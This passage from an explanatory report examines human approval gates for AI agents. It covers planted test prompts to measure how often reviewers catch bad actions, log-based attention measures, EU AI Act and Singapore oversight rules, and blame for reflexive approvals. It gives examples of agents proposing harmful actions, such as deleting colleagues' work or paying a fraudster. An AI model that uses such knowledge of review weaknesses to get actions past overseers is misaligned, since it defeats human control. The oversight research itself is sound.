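**The test items should vary in kind and difficulty.** One might delete a colleague's work, while another sends a file to the wrong customer or gives an agent too much access. A command to wipe the whole disk during a spelling correction is too obvious, like a gun on top of a purse. Past incidents, such as the deletion of the shared branches, provide more realistic material. Some tests should appear among dull, routine requests, because reviewers might otherwise stop checking those requests. Riz à Porta and colleagues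 would keep projecting some threats onto trays for the same reason.

The company also needs to count how many harmless actions people refuse. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Planting one prompt in every 50 would add only about 2% to the number of prompts. That would be enough to measure the catch rate over time, but may be too few to improve the rate. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, between a sixth and a quarter of the displays were planted.

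### How many test items are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches 3 of 20 planted actions, or 15%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is wide, from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were 3%, the reviewer would catch three or more only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 38%, they would catch three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

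| Planted actions caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 14 of 100 | 14% | 8% to 22% |
| 143 of 1,053 (Anthropic's testers) | 13.6% | 12% to 16% |

With 20 test items, a company can't tell whether its reviewer misses nearly everything or catches more than a third. With 100, it can at least rule out a catch rate of 30%. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many items.

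A person who answers 50 prompts a day, one of them planted, would need 100 working days to answer 100 planted prompts. A team of ten would need two weeks. That would be enough to produce a useful figure for the team, but ten results per person would be far too few to rank individuals.

Measuring a decline takes more items. A company would need about 105 early items and 105 late ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one among Anthropic's testers.

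### Why not just watch how people work?

Approval rates, clicks and reviewing times are already in the logs, so collecting them takes less work than planting items. As the earlier calculations showed, the approval rate is a poor guide to the catch rate when bad actions are rare. Dissanayake and colleagues compared several other measures in their study of 36 programmers.

| Measure | Defect resolved | Defect not resolved |
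|---|---|---|
| Confidence out of 5, first and second round | 4.3 and 4.2 | 4.1 and 3.9 |
| Self-rated thoroughness out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Points the eyes rested on, per minute | 147 | 167 |

Confidence barely differed between success and failure. The amount of typing, number of deletions, cursor speed, and heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish them either. Pauses in typing were more informative, perhaps because people stop typing when they read and think.

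Overall, people's eyes rested on fewer points per minute when they resolved the defect than when they failed to. But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and failed on another, the rate was higher when they succeeded. A company that set a single threshold on this rate for everyone could therefore flag the wrong people.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness have a similar problem. Comparing a person's rating with their usual one was informative, but comparing ratings between people was not. Reviewers would also have a reason to exaggerate if their employer were reading the answers.

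Clicks and time also gave mixed results in a study of students. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a coding tool that suggests one line at a time, and some of its suggestions are deliberately wrong. It might suggest `count--`, which lowers a counter, where the student needs `count++`, which raises it. The 55 students in the analysis didn't know about these checks beforehand.

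Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key failed more of the checks (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because students fail a check by accepting a wrong suggestion. Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.26). Failing the checks had little to do with how well students completed the task, perhaps because they could correct a bad line later, which a reviewer who approves a deletion may not be able to do.

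Review time is still the best measure a log can supply, especially when it is very short. Someone who approves a long script after one second can't have read it. But a long time proves little, since the reviewer may have been away from the screen. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that don't get longer when the actions become more complex. They also warn that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. If a company demands 20 seconds per review, its staff can open the prompt and wait. Reviewers can't raise their score on well-made planted items so easily, because they have to recognise the danger.

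### Trust, and looking for tests

People may resent a tool designed to expose their mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues call such monitoring workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. A company can reduce the risk by reporting results by team and using them to change the system. For example, if a team catches 14% of planted leaks, the company could block similar actions automatically instead of relying on prompts. Small samples are another reason not to punish anyone for a few misses.

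These safeguards won't satisfy everyone. The airport screeners who found their work more engaging had taken a job where testing is normal, but a programmer may see fake prompts in their own tool as a nuisance. Someone who already finds the prompts annoying could turn the gate off. We don't know how often that would happen, so a company should try the tests with volunteers first and track how many people leave the gate on.

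The other objection is that reviewers will learn to look for tests instead of danger. This is a problem if the tests have a recognisable style, as the airport images show. If the tests look like real bad actions, a reviewer can only find them by looking for danger, and refusing is right whether the prompt is planted or real.

Frequent tests could still lead a reviewer to refuse a real attack and then forget about it, assuming it was another test. The software can also help prevent this by identifying every test as soon as the reviewer answers. If no such message follows a refusal, an agent really did propose the action, and someone should find out why.

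## Who is responsible for an approval, and what do the rules require?

An approval gate stops some bad actions and records who allowed the rest. If an approved action does harm, the log shows the reviewer's name, even if the prompt was misleading or the reviewer had no time to read it. The European Union has passed a law requiring human oversight, but it covers only some agents and its oversight rules don't apply yet. Singapore has published voluntary guidance that fits agents more closely.

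### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

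- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve an action before it runs. A person watching live with a stop button might satisfy the text, but they could rarely stop a one-second deletion. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

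Article 14 names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve a prompt without reading it. The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure the rate.

The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or both. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

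*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an uneven division of responsibility for automation bias. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, while the deployer decides how many requests a reviewer answers each day. Article 26 requires deployers to give reviewers "necessary support", which could reasonably include a manageable workload, but the article doesn't specify this.

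### Which agents, and from when?

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus changed that date. The amendment entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
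|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that its rules for AI systems also apply to agents, so an agent must meet Article 14 only if it counts as high-risk. That depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do.

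*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the legal duties that likely apply to them. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. For coding agents, the paper lists other duties but not those for high-risk systems. Article 14 therefore usually doesn't cover coding agents, the source of most of the evidence on permission prompts.

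The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, may shift the boundary of the high-risk category. Under the draft, a system marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. This could include a general office agent that nobody designed for recruitment. The chapter on Annex III adds that regulators should judge agents working together towards a high-risk purpose as a single system, and that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by adding human involvement. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

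### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its framework for agents in January 2026 and expanded it in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance for organisations, not law. It recommends human approval before four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, with payments as a named example
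- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a set amount.

Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require reviewers to justify their decision in writing. If no supervisor is reachable, the software should block the action.

Unlike Article 14, the framework also recommends checking whether reviewers are still paying attention, by tracking how often they reject or change actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. IMDA says a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but careful reviewers also reject few actions when bad ones are rare. Setting reviewers a rejection target would mostly lead them to refuse more harmless actions. Planted test prompts would measure attention better,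 but the framework doesn't include them among its suggested audits.

A report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) on managing the risks of agents grew out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised. They accept that people can't approve every action, and want recorded human decisions at points chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They would let the organisation ask for approval less often as an agent proves reliable.

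| | Article 14 | Singapore's framework | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, for high-risk systems once it applies | No | No |
| When must a person approve first? | Only before acting on certain biometric matches | Before the four kinds of action above | At points the organisation chooses by risk |
| What about the approver's attention? | Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias | Audit rejections and response times | Reduce routine approvals as the agent proves reliable |

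A company that relaxes approval in this way needs a measure of the agent's reliability that doesn't come from the approvals. If tired reviewers approve 97% of the agent's actions and the company treats that as a 97% success rate, it will send them even fewer actions to check.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they follow some of the bad advice and override some of the good. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use. They also let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

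*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a similar complaint that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

Green's argument depends on whether organisations would use the system without the promise of oversight. Suppose 100 companies use an agent that would cause each of them one unit of harm if unsupervised, and reviewers prevent 14% of that harm, roughly the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The total harm is then 86 units. If all 100 companies would have used the agent without review, review has prevented 14 units. If only 50 would have, the promise of review has added 36. Requiring review therefore reduces harm only if more than 86 of the companies would have used the agent anyway. If reviewers prevented 76% of the harm, that threshold would fall to 24. The calculation leaves out the agent's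 benefits, but it shows how a weak safeguard can be worse than none if people rely on it when deciding whether to use the agent.

Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the task, and that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. Under the same rule, a company would have to measure its reviewers' catch rate before relying on them at an approval gate. Green doesn't conclude that governments should drop human oversight and let the algorithms run.

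The EU's draft guidelines partly address Green's concern, because adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a high-risk system from its other duties. European data-protection law, by contrast, restricts important decisions made solely by machines, so a company may add a person to the process to avoid those restrictions.

European courts have discounted this kind of nominal involvement. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender formally makes the final choice.

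These rulings protect the people a decision affects, but they don't settle how a reviewer, an employer and a software vendor should share the blame for a bad approval. No court or regulator seems to have ruled yet on a case where someone approved an AI agent's action by reflex.

### The nearest person takes the blame

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how the nearest human operator often takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the automation and the design of the controls had shaped what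 the operators could understand and do.

The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits Elish's point that blame can fall on a person out of proportion to the control they had. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet federal investigators had faulted both Uber and the operator.

A defender of human approval can reply that a named approver is useful even if they almost never refuse. Someone has to be able to explain why a payment went out, and a customer harmed by a mistake needs a person with the power to correct it. Many companies require a manager's signature on large payments. Managers rarely withhold it, but the requirement still discourages employees from submitting false claims, because somebody might check. An agent won't be embarrassed by a refusal, so the deterrent is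 weaker when an agent submits the request, but it still applies to the people who configure the agent and give it tasks.

This reply works only if the approver has real authority, including enough time and information to use it. It also depends on what the log contains. If the log holds only a name, a time and the word "approved", it points to the reviewer no matter what caused the failure. A fuller log would include the prompt as it appeared, how long the reviewer had it open, how many requests were waiting, and what information the software had but didn't show. It could show whether the reviewer made a mistake. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs, but doesn't require the logs to record what the reviewer saw.

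### The sixtieth request of the day

Suppose a clerk at a furniture company reviews payments proposed by an agent. A fraudster posing as the company's timber supplier emails new bank details, and the agent updates the supplier's record. The next afternoon, the agent asks the clerk to approve an €18,400 payment to the supplier. The request is the clerk's sixtieth prompt of the day. It correctly shows that the invoice matches an order, but it doesn't include the new account. The clerk approves the payment in four seconds, and the money goes to the fraudster.

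The clerk could have opened the supplier's record, noticed the change and phoned the supplier. But at five minutes each, checking every payment this way would take five hours a day. It would have been more realistic to check only the largest payments, or to tell a manager that 60 requests were too many to read. Reporting the mistake quickly might also have given the bank a chance to recover the money.

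The employer had more options. It could have required a call to a known phone number before anyone paid into a changed account. If there were two such payments a day, the calls would take ten minutes. It could have limited the number of requests per reviewer, or sent large payments to the buyer who deals with the supplier. It also needed to make sure nobody criticised the clerk for holding up a payment.

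The vendor was best placed to fix the prompt. Its software had a record that the account had changed the day before, and could have shown this beside the "allow" button or held the payment until someone confirmed the change. Binding the approval to the exact payment wouldn't have helped, because the software made exactly the payment the clerk approved.

A fair division of blame depends on the details. If the prompt had included a warning that nobody had confirmed the new account, and the clerk was free to hold the payment, much of the responsibility would be the clerk's, even on the sixtieth request. If the clerk had already complained about the workload, more of it would shift to the employer. If other customers had lost money in the same way and the vendor had left the prompt unchanged, the vendor would bear much of the blame.

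Under Nannini and colleagues' classification, this agent isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply even after December 2027. Contracts, employment law and payment law would decide who bears the loss, and the result could differ between countries. Singapore's guidance recommends human approval for payments, and the company followed that recommendation but still lost the money. The recommended audit of response times might have helped more, since weeks of four-second approvals would have shown that the clerk wasn't checking bank accounts.
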